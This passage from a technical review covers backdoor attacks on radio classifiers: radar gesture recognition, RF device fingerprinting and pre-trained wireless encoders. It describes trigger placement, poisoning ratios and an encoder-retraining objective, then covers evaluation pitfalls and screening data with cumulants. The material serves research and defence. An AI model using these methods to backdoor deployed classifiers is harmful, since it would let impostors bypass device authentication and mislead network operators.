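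The radar turns each movement into 32 images that show the distance and angle of whatever reflected the waves. A neural network assigns the movement to one of six classes, such as push, pull or left swipe. The researchers recorded three people making 8,640 movements in a dormitory hallway, and the system was 99.42% accurate when not under attack. They carried out the attacks in a classroom, so the trigger had to work in a room absent from the clean training data.

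Bi and colleagues assume that the attacker is one of several people who contribute training data. They used SHAP to find the images that most affect the network's answer, and a radar simulator to find the best place for the plate on the body. They recorded movements with the plate in that place, put 8 of those images into each poisoned example and gave the example a false label. The injection rate was 40%, but they don't state whether this is a share of one class or of the whole training set. At test time, the attacker performed the complete movement with a real plate taped on.

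The attack made the classifier mistake a push for a pull, or a left swipe for a right swipe, more than 80% of the time on average. Movements that follow different paths were harder to confuse. The classifier mistook a push for a right swipe just over 60% of the time and for an anticlockwise turn just over 70% of the time. Plates of 2 by 2 inches and 4 by 4 inches worked about equally well.

The plate's position mattered more than its size. In one comparison, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. Moving the plate to a poor position such as the leg reduced this to 66%, poisoning the first eight images instead of the most important ones reduced it to 57%, and doing both reduced it to 48%. Hiding the plate under clothing made almost no difference, at 82%, because the waves pass through fabric.

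Bi and colleagues also tested the attack at angles and distances that were missing from the training data. It worked every time at seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and failed occasionally when the distance varied between 0.8 and 2 metres. They used their best model for these tests, whereas the main results are averages over 30 training runs, so a typical backdoored model would probably do worse.

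The attack is less stealthy than the published radio attacks. Clean accuracy was about 95% for the push-to-pull backdoor and 90% for the left-to-right one, which is 4 to 9 points below the unattacked system. An operator who knew the expected accuracy could notice the drop.

These experiments show that a trigger can still work on real hardware and in a different room. They are weaker evidence about modulation classifiers, which receive signals from other people's transmitters and usually work on I/Q samples instead of radar images. A metal plate beside a communication link would add another synchronized echo of the legitimate signal. Receivers pick up such echoes all the time, so a classifier that treated one as a trigger would also mislabel ordinary signals.

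In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022) also sent a backdoor trigger through the air, using ultrasound to attack speech recognition. They played the trigger to an Android application on actual hardware and changed the application's output. Because people cannot hear the trigger, the attacker can make it long without raising suspicion. A radio attacker has less freedom to lengthen a trigger, because a longer one overlaps more of the signal and uses more power.

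A non-exhaustive literature search in October 2026 found no over-the-air hardware test of a backdoor in a modulation classifier. A convincing test would use separate radios for the legitimate sender, the attacker and the receiver. The attacker's radio would run on its own clock and oscillator, and the testers would move it between trials. They would report the range of timing errors and the trigger's received power relative to the signal's. They would also transmit random noise at the same power as the trigger, to check that the trigger has more effect than ordinary interference.

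## Backdoors in device identification and in pre-trained models

In RF fingerprinting, each class is one physical radio, so a backdoor can let an intruder impersonate an authorised device. The fingerprint may also be the only check the intruder has to pass. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) explains that many cheap connected devices lack the power for public-key cryptography, and that renewing shared secret keys on them is difficult. Fingerprinting is most attractive for these devices, but they are also the hardest to give a second, cryptographic check.

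Zhang and colleagues write the received signal as

y = R(h ∗ F_k(x)) + n,

where x is the signal the device was meant to send, F_k is the distortion from the hardware of device k, h is the channel with its echoes, R is the receiver's own distortion and n is noise. The symbol ∗ stands for adding up the delayed and weakened copies that the channel produces. The classifier has to work out k from y. The distortion F_k is so small that a receiver can correct for it and read the data normally, so a trigger may only have to outweigh slight differences between devices.

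According to *Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fingerprinting networks usually train only on the preamble, so that they do not learn patterns that belong to the protocol. This helps an impostor who adds a trigger to their own preamble. The preamble is the same in every transmission, and the receiver has to find it before cutting out the recording, so the trigger appears at the same place in each recording.

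How much a backdoor helps an intruder depends on the kind of classifier. A closed-set classifier assigns every signal to one of the devices it knows, so an unknown radio gets an authorised label even without a backdoor. The backdoor lets the intruder choose the label, for example to match a stolen network address. An open-set classifier can also reject a signal as unfamiliar, so the backdoor would have to prevent that rejection. The two attacks described below were tested on closed-set classifiers, with triggers added only to signals from known devices. The results show that one known device can pass for another, but not whether an unknown radio can pass for a known device.

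### Placing the trigger with an explanation method

Tang and colleagues' jointly trained trigger worked on ORACLE's 16 radios, but the attacker had to control the training. In Zhao and colleagues' explanation-guided attack on cloud-stored recordings, the attacker has only the stolen recordings and their device labels, and builds the trigger in three steps.

1. The attacker trains two small networks on the stolen recordings. One is a substitute classifier. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses a recording into a few features (the encoder's job) and then rebuilds the recording from them (the decoder's job).
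2. An explanation method called LIME finds the part of the recording that most strongly suggests the target device. The trigger goes there.
3. The encoder computes features for every stolen recording of the target device. The average of these features supplies the trigger's values.

LIME works by deleting parts of the input. Each recording has 256 I/Q samples, which the attacker divides into eight blocks of 32. LIME sets random blocks to zero, runs the substitute classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

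Σ π(x′)·(f(x′) − g(x′))².

Here x′ is an altered copy, f is the substitute classifier and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Suppose the probability of the target device drops from 0.9 to 0.4 whenever the third block is missing and barely changes otherwise. The linear model then gives the third block a weight of about 0.5 and the others almost none. The attacker averages each block's weight over all stolen recordings of the target device and picks the block with the highest average.

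The average features are meant to make the chosen block look like the target device, so that the victim's network learns the false match easily. The paper does not explain how to turn a compressed set of features into 32 I/Q samples, so anyone repeating the attack would have to work this out.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on ORACLE, on two collections of consumer Wi-Fi cards (CORES with 58 devices and WiSig with 130), and on ten transmitters of their own that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power protocol for sensors. On the three Wi-Fi datasets, the attack success rate was 97% to 100% for three types of network that take I/Q samples as input. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points on ORACLE and by at most 2 on CORES and WiSig.

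The paper's comparisons suggest that the autoencoder contributes little to the success rate. Random noise placed in the block that LIME chose had a success rate within 1.6 points of the full method's in every I/Q test on Wi-Fi. The autoencoder's main benefits were a smaller trigger and, in some cases, better clean accuracy. The case for LIME is also incomplete. A strong change to the first eight samples, made without an explanation method, succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the paper did not test a weak trigger in a block that LIME ranked low.

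Many fingerprinting systems convert I/Q samples to a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of the recording. The conversion weakened this attack only slightly. Against a convolutional network, the attack's success rate on ORACLE was 93.8% with spectrograms and 97.9% with I/Q samples, and on WiSig it was slightly higher with spectrograms. On the LoRa data, success rates fell with spectrograms for this trigger and the three others in the comparison. The journal version, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extends the study to signals recorded under different conditions from the training data.

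As with the jointly trained trigger, the poisoning may make one class conspicuously large. The paper does not state whether the attacker relabels the poisoned recordings, though its diagram of the attack seems to show them with the target device's label. If the attacker relabels them and draws them evenly from all devices, the target device has nearly three times as many recordings as any other device in ORACLE, and about 15 times as many in WiSig.

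### Planting a backdoor before the classifier exists

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues published an attack on a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called its representation. The user adds a classifier that identifies the device from this representation.

Encoders learn from unlabelled recordings. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pre-trained models for radio, describes two common methods. Contrastive learning compares different views of the data, typically so that two altered copies of one recording get similar representations. Masked reconstruction hides parts of a recording and trains the network to fill them in. Neither method involves devices or labels, so the attacker ties each trigger to a fixed representation instead of a target label:

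1. Download a clean encoder f and collect unlabelled recordings from some other dataset. In the experiments, this collection was a fifth of the size of the pre-training data.
2. Create eight triggers, each a burst of random noise 48 samples long. Some are sign-reversed copies of others.
3. Choose a representation e_j for each trigger t_j. One is all zeros, one is all ones, and the rest are cosine waves of different frequencies and sizes, half of them with the sign reversed.
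4. Put triggers in 10% of the recordings and retrain the encoder.
5. Publish the result as an improved version.

The retraining minimises

Σ ‖f_b(x) − f(x)‖² + Σ ‖f_b(x + t_j) − e_j‖²,

where f_b is the backdoored encoder. The first sum runs over clean recordings and keeps their representations as they were. The second runs over the poisoned recordings and pushes each one towards the representation chosen for its trigger.

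The backdoor can carry over to a classifier that the attacker has never seen. Suppose, for example, that a representation has two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and a user trains a classifier for three sensors. It scores sensor A as r₁, sensor B as r₂ and sensor C as −r₁ − r₂, and picks the highest score. If the encoder outputs (2, 0) for the first trigger, the classifier labels any signal containing that trigger as A. An output of (0, 2) gives B, and (−1, −1) gives C. The attacker could choose these outputs without knowing that the sensors existed, because outputs pointing in different directions would probably get different labels.

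The attacker picks the outputs without knowing where the real devices' representations lie, so some outputs may be far from all of them. An open-set classifier might reject signals that produce those outputs, which would stop an impostor but not an attacker who only wants to block legitimate devices.

### What the reported rates measure

Zhao and colleagues mainly report the share of triggered recordings that the classifier assigns to any wrong device, rather than the usual attack success rate. They also report how many different devices the eight triggers reach, as a fraction of eight. The table gives the range of each measure over the encoders they tested, with that fraction converted to a number of devices.

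| Dataset | Devices | Wrong device, I/Q samples | Wrong device, spectrograms | Wrong device by guessing | Devices reached by eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 16 | 90.8–93.7% | 92.8–93.8% | 93.8% | 2–8 |
| WiSig | 130 | 89.7–98.6% | 94.9–98.8% | 99.2% | 5–8 |
| CORES | 58 | 87.3–96.6% | 94.3–97.3% | 98.3% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 72.8–85.8% | 86.3–89.5% | 90% | 3–7 |
| Researchers' own (LoRa) | 10 | 89.4–90.8% | 89.9–90.4% | 90% | 3–5 |

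The guessing column assumes equal numbers of recordings from each device. A classifier that guesses among 10 devices is wrong 90% of the time. A perfect trigger that makes every signal look like one device also produces a 90% error rate, because a tenth of the signals come from that device. The measure cannot distinguish reliable impersonation from a classifier that is only guessing. Either outcome disrupts a network, but an impostor needs to know how often one trigger produces a particular label, and the paper does not report this. The second measure does not provide this rate either, because its definition does not specify how many recordings must get a label before the device counts as reached.

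In a control test, the same triggers lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on clean encoders by less than 6%, so the backdoor caused most of the wrong labels. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point, and by about 5.5 points in the worst case. The trigger's power was 22 to 23 dB below the signal's. If that figure is an average over the whole 256-sample recording, the trigger was about 15 dB below the signal in the samples it occupied.

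Converting the signals to spectrograms did not protect the user. For the two encoder designs tested on both kinds of input, the wrong-device rate was higher with spectrograms in nine of ten comparisons. This is less surprising than in the cloud attack, where the user chooses the conversion after the poisoning. Here the attacker retrains an encoder that already takes spectrograms as input, so the encoder learns the backdoor from spectrograms.

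The journal version adds a test with five LoRa devices at three positions in an office. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective at all three positions, though the wrong-device rate was lower at the one closest to the receiver. The signals travelled through a real room, but the paper describes inserting the triggers into I/Q data and doesn't describe a separate transmitter for them.

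### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Users often fine-tune an encoder, training part of it further on their own labelled recordings. Zhao and colleagues retrained different shares of the encoder's parameters on clean data. Clean accuracy rose, but the wrong-device rate and the number of devices reached stayed high in most cases. Even with 60% of the parameters retrained, the only drop they point out is a slight one for one encoder working on I/Q samples.

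The journal version gives two explanations. The units that respond to a trigger may stay inactive on clean recordings, so training on clean recordings barely changes those units. Training with device labels may also do little to break the link between a trigger and its fixed representation.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter as much for removing a backdoor as the share of parameters retrained. For the cloud attack, Zhao and colleagues removed half of the network's units and retrained the rest on clean data. On the Wi-Fi data, the attack's success rate was still 71% to 100% after retraining at the original learning rate, but 8% to 71% at five times that rate. The fine-tuning tests on pre-trained encoders varied the share of parameters but not the learning rate, so they do not rule out that a higher rate would work better.

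Zhao and colleagues also tried a repair method from image recognition. It fine-tunes a copy of the encoder by contrastive learning, then trains the backdoored encoder to imitate that copy. On CORES with I/Q samples, the wrong-device rate fell from 87–97% to 11–33%. On ORACLE it never fell below 66%. Some of the remaining errors are ordinary misclassifications, because the rate includes every wrong label. For example, one repaired ORACLE encoder had a wrong-device rate of 76%, but its classifier also mislabeled half of the clean recordings. The repair reduced clean accuracy in about a third of cases, once from 91% to 51%.

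### Downloading a radio model in 2026

Reusing encoders is becoming standard practice. *Radio-FM* (2026) presents an encoder pre-trained on a large collection of unlabelled radio signals, which users adapt by fine-tuning or linear probing. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, so it would leave any backdoor in the encoder intact.

Larger encoders may be easier to backdoor. Zhao and colleagues compared encoders with 0.6, 1.3 and 2.3 million parameters and found that the larger ones could hold more triggers without losing effectiveness. *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that models with billions of parameters have spare capacity in which an attacker could hide a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues' result is consistent with this warning, but their largest encoder was hundreds of times smaller than those models.

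*A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) raises a different risk, poisoned recordings in the huge datasets used for pre-training. An attacker who poisoned this data would not have to republish anything, and the original publisher could unknowingly release the backdoored model. A limited literature search in October 2026 found warnings of this kind but no demonstrated backdoor in a large wireless model.

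The closest recent demonstration, *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), is in audio. Its attack also starts from a clean model's published weights, without the original training data or any knowledge of the later task. The attacker plays a single trigger sound, which the system records together with a user's unknown speech. A comparable radio attack would have to transmit the trigger over someone else's signal.

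Someone who downloads a radio model should first establish where it came from. *DSBA* (2026), an attack on image encoders, applies only when the user takes an encoder from an untrusted source, and the radio attack likewise depends on a republished copy. Comparing the file's checksum with the original publisher's would expose such a copy, unless it is presented as a new version. In that case the user can run both versions on ordinary signals and compare their representations. The attack trains the backdoored encoder to reproduce the original's representations, so a supposed improvement that barely changes them is suspicious. An attacker could avoid this suspicion by also improving the encoder.

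A user who builds a classifier on a downloaded encoder should test the finished classifier as well as the encoder. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on pre-trained models whose backdoor passes to the systems that users build on them. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) looks for triggered inputs using only the input and the suspect encoder, which would suit a user who has no access to the pre-training data, but its tests are on images.

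## Checking a reported attack success rate

Published success rates for radio backdoors range from 23% to 100%, but they mean little without the test conditions, which can make a trigger that does nothing score 100% or a working trigger look weak. A reader can check most of these conditions in the paper, starting with the definition of success.

### Classes, poisoning ratio and trigger power

Attack success rate is usually measured only on test signals from outside the target class, as in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026). A model that guesses evenly among K labels scores 1/K, which is 50% with two classes, 9% with 11 and 4% with 24. A rate of 60% is therefore close to guessing with two classes but far above it with 11.

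Some papers use a looser definition of success. Huang and colleagues, for example, count any wrong label. This makes no difference in their two-class test, where the only wrong label for an 8PSK signal is the target, BPSK. With 11 modulations, a model guessing at random would have a success rate of 91% under the same rule.

To interpret a poisoning ratio, the reader needs to know what it is a percentage of. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of recordings for their jointly trained trigger, but only 1% of all I/Q samples, because the attacker altered a tenth of each poisoned recording. The 4% that Salmi and Bogucka give for their explanation-guided attack is a share of the samples within a symbol, so readers can't tell from it how many training examples the attacker altered.

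It helps to convert every poisoning ratio into the share of poisoned examples among those that carry the target label, because the network learns the label from these examples. The phase-rotation attack adds 100 relabelled recordings to 800 genuine ones, so the share is 11%. In Zhao and colleagues' main modulation experiment, the share is about 73% if the attacker draws the poisoned recordings evenly from all 24 classes.

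A reader also needs to know the trigger's power relative to the signal's power in the samples it alters, the number of those samples, and the SNR. Together these give the trigger's total energy relative to the noise, which limits how well any classifier could detect the trigger.

### SNR, channel and number of runs

A success rate averaged over all SNRs can hide large differences between them. A quarter of RML2016.10a has an SNR of −12 dB or lower, where every model compared in *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2025) was less than 30% accurate. Newer networks have not changed this much, since *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still reports only small differences between methods below −10 dB. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by testing modulations only at 30 dB, so their 100% success rate applies only to very clean signals.

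A reader should check whether the trigger passed through a channel in both training and testing, whether that channel was separate from the legitimate signal's, and whether the carrier phase was random.

The number of test signals limits the precision of a reported success rate. Huang and colleagues tested 200 triggered signals, so even if the attack had succeeded on all of them, the true rate could be as low as about 98.5%. Precision matters more when two attacks have similar success rates. At 8 dB, the explanation-guided trigger beat the input-agnostic one by only 1.2 points. If each rate came from 1,000 signals, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points. The paper comparing them used 20,000 test examples but does not give the number at each SNR.

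Attack success rates also vary between training runs, and testing on more signals does not remove this variation. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn a backdoor more or less well. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu averaged their results over 50 repetitions. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for every possible target label and found a standard deviation of at most 0.16 percentage points. Salmi and Bogucka do not state how many times they trained the networks in the explanation-guided study.

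### How often untriggered signals get the target label

The most important check, and the one papers most easily leave out, is to compare the reported success rate with the untriggered baseline. This baseline is the share of untriggered signals from other classes that the backdoored model assigns to the target label. Only the part of the success rate above this baseline is due to the trigger.

The baseline is usually small at high SNR but can be very large at low SNR, because a network that cannot recognize a signal still outputs a label, and it may output the same one nearly every time. *A Radio Signal Modulation Recognition Algorithm Based on Residual Networks* (2019) describes a network that labelled almost every signal AM-DSB at −12 dB. An attacker who picked AM-DSB as the target could report a success rate near 100% against that network without poisoning anything. *Biologically Inspired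 Radio Signal Feature Extraction with Sparse Denoising Autoencoders* (2016) reports a milder case, in which the classifier labelled signals GMSK too often as the noise increased.

Poisoning can make a network choose the target label by default, which may be what happened in the rotation attack at −20 dB. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples of each of 11 modulations at that SNR, and the attacker relabels 55 examples from each of the ten other modulations as the target, 5% of the total. The target label now has 1,550 examples and every other label has 945. A network that cannot tell the signals apart therefore does best by always choosing the target, which gives an attack success rate of 100%. Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it would be 9% no matter which label the network always chose.

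The baseline can also be high on good links if the attacker picks two modulations that the classifier already confuses. At 12 dB, *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* reports less than 50% accuracy on WBFM, an analogue modulation, and finds that the network misclassifies a substantial proportion of WBFM signals as AM-DSB. The success rate of an attack that turns WBFM into AM-DSB would therefore include many errors that the classifier makes anyway.

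A second control runs the triggered signals through a model trained on clean data, to show whether the trigger would mislead a classifier even without a backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this for text classifiers in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. One attack rewrites sentences in a style, such as poetry, that serves as the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset, it succeeded on 90.0% of sentences against a poisoned model and on 88.6% against a clean one. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed in meaning so that the "wrong" label was correct.

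Image triggers can also work on a classifier that has not been poisoned. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports success rates of 41% to 76% on a clean classifier and 82% to 97% on a poisoned one.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean models' success rates on the same triggered inputs. This difference can detect a trigger that misleads every model, but not the default-label problem. The table uses invented figures to show the share of very noisy signals from other classes that receive the target label.

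| Model | Untriggered signals | Triggered signals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 9% | 9% |
| Backdoored | 85% | 86% |

Shen and colleagues' difference is 77 points here, but the trigger contributes only one of those points. A tester needs all four figures, which cover the clean and backdoored models with and without the trigger. The increase from untriggered to triggered signals in the backdoored model measures the trigger's effect, and the same increase in the clean model shows how much of that effect occurs without a backdoor.

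If a paper omits the untriggered baseline, a reader can often put an upper limit on it. Suppose the backdoored model has clean accuracy a on K equally common classes. Even if every error consists of giving the target label to another class, the baseline is at most

K(1 − a) / (K − 1).

Zhao and colleagues' lowest clean accuracy on the 24 modulations is 92.1%. At that accuracy, ordinary errors could put at most 8% of signals from other classes into the target class, so the trigger accounts for at least 92 points of their 100% attack success rate. With 11 classes and an accuracy of 30%, the limit is 77%, so ordinary errors alone could explain most success rates.

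Huang and colleagues come closest to reporting the baseline directly. Their classifier has only two classes, so any 8PSK signal it misclassifies without the trigger is labeled BPSK. These errors are rare above about −5 dB, so the added burst must cause most of the near-100% attack success in that range. However, the burst might also cause a clean model to misclassify the signals.

### A worked example at −16 dB

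Salmi and Bogucka's explanation-guided attack succeeded 68.7% of the time at −16 dB against a convolutional network. The paper's formula for the trigger lets readers calculate how visible such a trigger could be.

In that formula, α is the length of the whole trigger, so even at the strongest setting the trigger's total energy is 15 dB below the energy of one average signal sample. At an SNR of −16 dB, the noise in each sample is 16 dB above the signal. An ideal detector, given the trigger's exact shape and position, can compare the trigger's total energy with the noise energy in one sample. That ratio is −15 − 16 = −31 dB, so the trigger's total energy is less than a thousandth of the noise energy in one sample.

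No classifier can respond to a trigger more reliably than this detector. If E is the trigger's total energy and σ² is the noise power per sample, the trigger can raise the share of signals with the target label by at most

2Φ(√(E / 2σ²)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At −31 dB, this is 1.6 percentage points.

The simulation may differ from the printed formula and apply the 15 dB limit to each sample. A 32-sample trigger would then have 32 times the energy, or 15 dB more. The network's input is a block of 14 symbols, and combining a trigger from all 14 would add another 11.5 dB. The table shows the detector's signal-to-noise ratio in each case and the most that the trigger could add to the success rate.

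| The 15 dB limit applies to | One symbol | 14 symbols combined |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger, as printed | −31 dB, 1.6 points | −19.5 dB, 6 points |
| Each of 32 samples | −16 dB, 9 points | −4.5 dB, 33 points |

The printed formula gives a success rate of 68.7% only if the classifier already assigns the target label to at least 63% of untriggered signals. In the most favourable case in the table, that share is still 36%, four times what random guessing among 11 modulations would give.

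These figures assume that the SNR is per I/Q sample, the noise is Gaussian, the window has the signal's average power, and the trigger and the signal pass through the same channel. They also assume that the attacker used the strongest of the four settings and that the detector is given the phase of every symbol. The simulation gave each symbol a random phase, so a real network would do worse than the limits in the table.

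A larger trigger could explain the result. The method allows two windows of 64 samples each. If the limit applies to each sample and the attacker alters both windows in all 14 symbols, the trigger could add up to 60 points. But that would mean altering 20% of the samples, five times the ratio given in the paper.

Salmi and Bogucka attribute the attack's success at low SNR to the trigger's position in the most vulnerable part of the signal. A good position could help a network learn the trigger, but it cannot raise the limit, because the ideal detector is already given the trigger's position. The success rate also rose only from 68.7% to 80.3% as the SNR increased from −16 to 16 dB, which cut the noise power to about 1/1,600 of its initial value. One would expect such a large change in noise to make much more difference with such a weak trigger.

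A default label is a plausible explanation. If the classifier was less than 30% accurate at −16 dB, as the models tested on RadioML data were, a baseline of 77% or more would be consistent with its clean accuracy. The two attacks in the same comparison scored only 22.7% and 41.4% at this SNR, but each used a separately poisoned network that could have had a different default label.

Measuring how often the backdoored network labels untriggered signals from other classes as the target at −16 dB would show whether the trigger worked. If the rate is near 69%, the trigger had almost no effect. If it is near 9%, the trigger worked and must have been much stronger than the printed formula allows, which measuring its power would confirm.

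The same calculation gives more reason to doubt the success rates reported for Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier attack. Its trigger is about 34 dB below the signal on average, so the trigger's total energy over a 160-sample symbol is about 12 dB below that of one average signal sample. At −8 dB, such a trigger could add at most 6 points to the success rate, but the reported rate is above 92%. At 8 dB, it could add at most 35 points, but the reported rate is about 95%. A default label cannot account for the rest at 8 dB if the network was at least 50% accurate on clean signals, because the baseline would then be at most 55% and the total at most 90%.

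### Comparing figures across papers

Papers on new attacks often rerun older attacks for comparison, and the results can be quite different from those in the original papers. The table compares some of these results.

| Attack and study | Classes | Poisoning ratio | SNR | Attack success rate | Untriggered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | 2 | 100 recordings, described as 10% | −20 to 18 dB | Above 90% | Not reported |
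| Rotation, rerun in the amplifier study | 11 | 12% of symbols | 8 dB | 95% | Not reported |
| Rotation, rerun in the amplifier study | 11 | 5% of symbols | Low | Below 80% | Not reported |
| Input-agnostic, rerun in the amplifier study | 11 | 15% of symbols | 8 dB | 95% | Not reported |
| Input-agnostic, rerun in the amplifier study | 11 | 5% of symbols | Low | Below 70% | Not reported |
| Input-agnostic, rerun in the explanation-guided study | 11 | About 4% of samples in a symbol | −16 to 16 dB | 41–81% | Not reported |
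| Clean-label, Huang and colleagues | 2 | 40% of the target class | −20 to 18 dB | Almost 100% | Low above −5 dB |
| Jointly trained, Zhao and colleagues | 24 | 10% of recordings | 30 dB | 100% | At most 8% |

The rotation attack may have needed about five times as much poisoning in the amplifier study's rerun as in Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's test, measured as a share of the examples with the target label, even though the reported rates of 12% and 10% are similar. In Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's test, poisoned recordings made up about 11% of those examples. The amplifier study used 10,000 symbols from 11 modulations, about 909 of each if they were equally common, so poisoning 12% of all symbols means altering 1,200. If the rerun relabelled whole symbols from the other modulations, about 57% of the examples with the target label were poisoned.

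The rerun used OFDM signals, VT-CNN2 instead of a deeper network, and a fading channel with a phase offset, so it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. The amplifier paper does not give the range of that offset or the rotation angle. Since a rotation trigger cannot work with a uniformly random phase, the 95% success rate at 8 dB suggests that the offset had a narrower range. The drop below 80% at low SNR is more plausible than the original paper's success at −20 dB. However, neither study has an untriggered baseline, so neither shows how much of its low-SNR success came from the rotation.

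The two sets of results for the input-agnostic attack come from the same researchers, but the experiments differed in more than the amount of poisoning. The two poisoning ratios measure different things, and the explanation-guided study used longer symbols and gave every symbol a random phase. The drop in success rate at 8 dB from 95% to 78% could therefore be due to less poisoning, the random phase or something else.

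Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because the attacks share a dataset and a channel, but the results still depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each rival attack. Salmi and Bogucka ran the older attacks themselves, and a poorly chosen rotation angle for an older attack, for example, would make their own look better. An assessor choosing between published attacks should therefore rerun each one on the classifier being tested, with several settings, instead of ranking them by their published rates.

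### What a report should state

A report of a backdoor attack on a radio classifier should state:

- the number of classes, the target label and the classes from which the triggered test signals came;
- the number of poisoned examples, with their share of the whole training set and of the examples carrying the target label;
- the number of samples the trigger alters and its power relative to the signal in those samples, or the angle if the trigger is a rotation;
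- the attack success rate and clean accuracy at each SNR;
- the channel that the trigger passed through in training and in testing, including whether the phase was random;
- the number of test signals, the number of training runs and the spread of results between runs;
- the share of triggered and of untriggered signals from other classes that receive the target label, for both the backdoored model and a model trained on clean data.

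## Screening the training data

An owner who has the training recordings can check them for poisoned ones before relying on the classifier. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, points out that this requires access to the data. A developer who downloads a pre-trained network never sees the recordings used to train it. A customer who outsources training can screen the recordings they send, but not any that the training company adds.

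The best first step is a label check that needs no training, because the suspect data cannot influence it. Outlier scores and clustering come next, and both require the owner to train a disposable network on the suspect data and examine its activations.

### Comparing labels with cumulants

Cumulants are combinations of averages that describe the shape of a distribution. Swami and Sadler (2000), in *Hierarchical digital modulation classification using cumulants*, proposed identifying digital modulations by their fourth-order cumulants, which use fourth powers of the samples. For samples y that average to zero, one of these is

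C42 = mean(|y|⁴) − |mean(y²)|² − 2·(mean(|y|²))².

Dividing the result by the square of the average power removes the effect of signal strength. The values below are for an average power of 1 and one sample per symbol.

Every 8PSK point has power 1, so mean(|y|⁴) is 1. The squares y² are spread evenly over four directions, so they average to zero and C42 = 1 − 0 − 2 = −1.

In 16QAM, a quarter of the symbols have 0.2 times the average power, half have the average power and a quarter have 1.8 times the average. The mean of |y|⁴ is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3.24 = 1.32. The mean of y² is again zero, so C42 = 1.32 − 0 − 2 = −0.68.

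Rotating a signal by θ doesn't change C42, because it leaves |y| unchanged and turns mean(y²) by 2θ without changing its magnitude. A 16QAM recording that an attacker has rotated and labelled 8PSK therefore still has a C42 of about −0.68. *Polar Feature Based Deep Architectures for Automatic Modulation Classification Considering Channel Fading* (2018) describes the usual decision rule, which is to pick the modulation with the nearest theoretical value. The boundary between these two modulations is −0.84, so the rule would classify the recording as 16QAM despite its label.

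Another cumulant, C40 = mean(y⁴) − 3·(mean(y²))², can also reveal the trigger. Its magnitude is 0.68 for 16QAM and 0 for 8PSK, and rotating the signal by θ shifts the phase of C40 by 4θ. If the C40 of a suspect group differs in phase by 40 degrees from that of trusted 16QAM recordings, the attacker probably rotated the signals by 10 degrees or an equivalent angle such as 100. This works only if the recordings share a phase reference, which the rotation attack also needs.

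### Why one recording is not enough

O'Shea and colleagues generated about 8 samples per symbol, so a 128-sample recording contains only 8 to 16 symbols. Even with 16 symbols and no noise, C42 depends heavily on which symbols the recording contains. If twelve 16QAM symbols have average power, two are weak and two are strong, mean(|y|⁴) is 1.16 instead of 1.32, and C42 is about −0.84, which is on the boundary.

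The mean of y² is also not exactly zero over so few symbols, which lowers C42 by about 0.08 on average. A rough calculation for 16 noise-free 16QAM symbols gives a mean C42 of −0.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The nearest-value rule would misclassify more than a quarter of such recordings as 8PSK.

Noise causes a different error because it raises the measured power by which the inspector divides, while Gaussian noise adds nothing to a fourth-order cumulant on average. At an SNR of 10 dB, this shrinks C42 to 83% of its true value, so the value for 8PSK becomes −0.83 and about half of the genuine 8PSK recordings would look like 16QAM. *Automatic Modulation Classification using a Waveform Signature* (2024) notes that accuracy at low SNR requires knowing the noise power, which the inspector can subtract before dividing. This is easy with RML2016.10a because it gives the SNR of every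 recording.

Pulse shaping, the filtering that keeps a signal within its band, also moves C42 towards zero if the inspector uses all the samples instead of one per symbol. With an ideal band-limiting pulse, the values shrink in magnitude to two-thirds, about −0.67 for 8PSK and −0.45 for 16QAM. Echoes have a similar effect. The inspector should therefore recover the symbols first or measure C42 on trusted recordings made under the same conditions.

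Averaging over a group of recordings removes most of the random variation. For 100 rotated 16QAM recordings, the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.015, so an average of −0.76 is clearly on the 16QAM side of the boundary. Finding the right group is difficult. Averaging the whole 8PSK class hides the attack, because 800 genuine recordings and 100 rotated ones give about −0.96 in theory, which an inspector could easily attribute to the channel. Selecting the recordings with the highest C42 doesn't help either, because their average would be high even in a clean class. The inspector has to choose the group using other information, such as the contributor, the upload date or a cluster of activations.

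### What a cumulant check misses

This check cannot detect Huang and colleagues' clean-label attack. A BPSK signal has a C42 of 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, and the attacker's disturbance is too weak to change that noticeably, so the recording still measures as BPSK, which matches its label.

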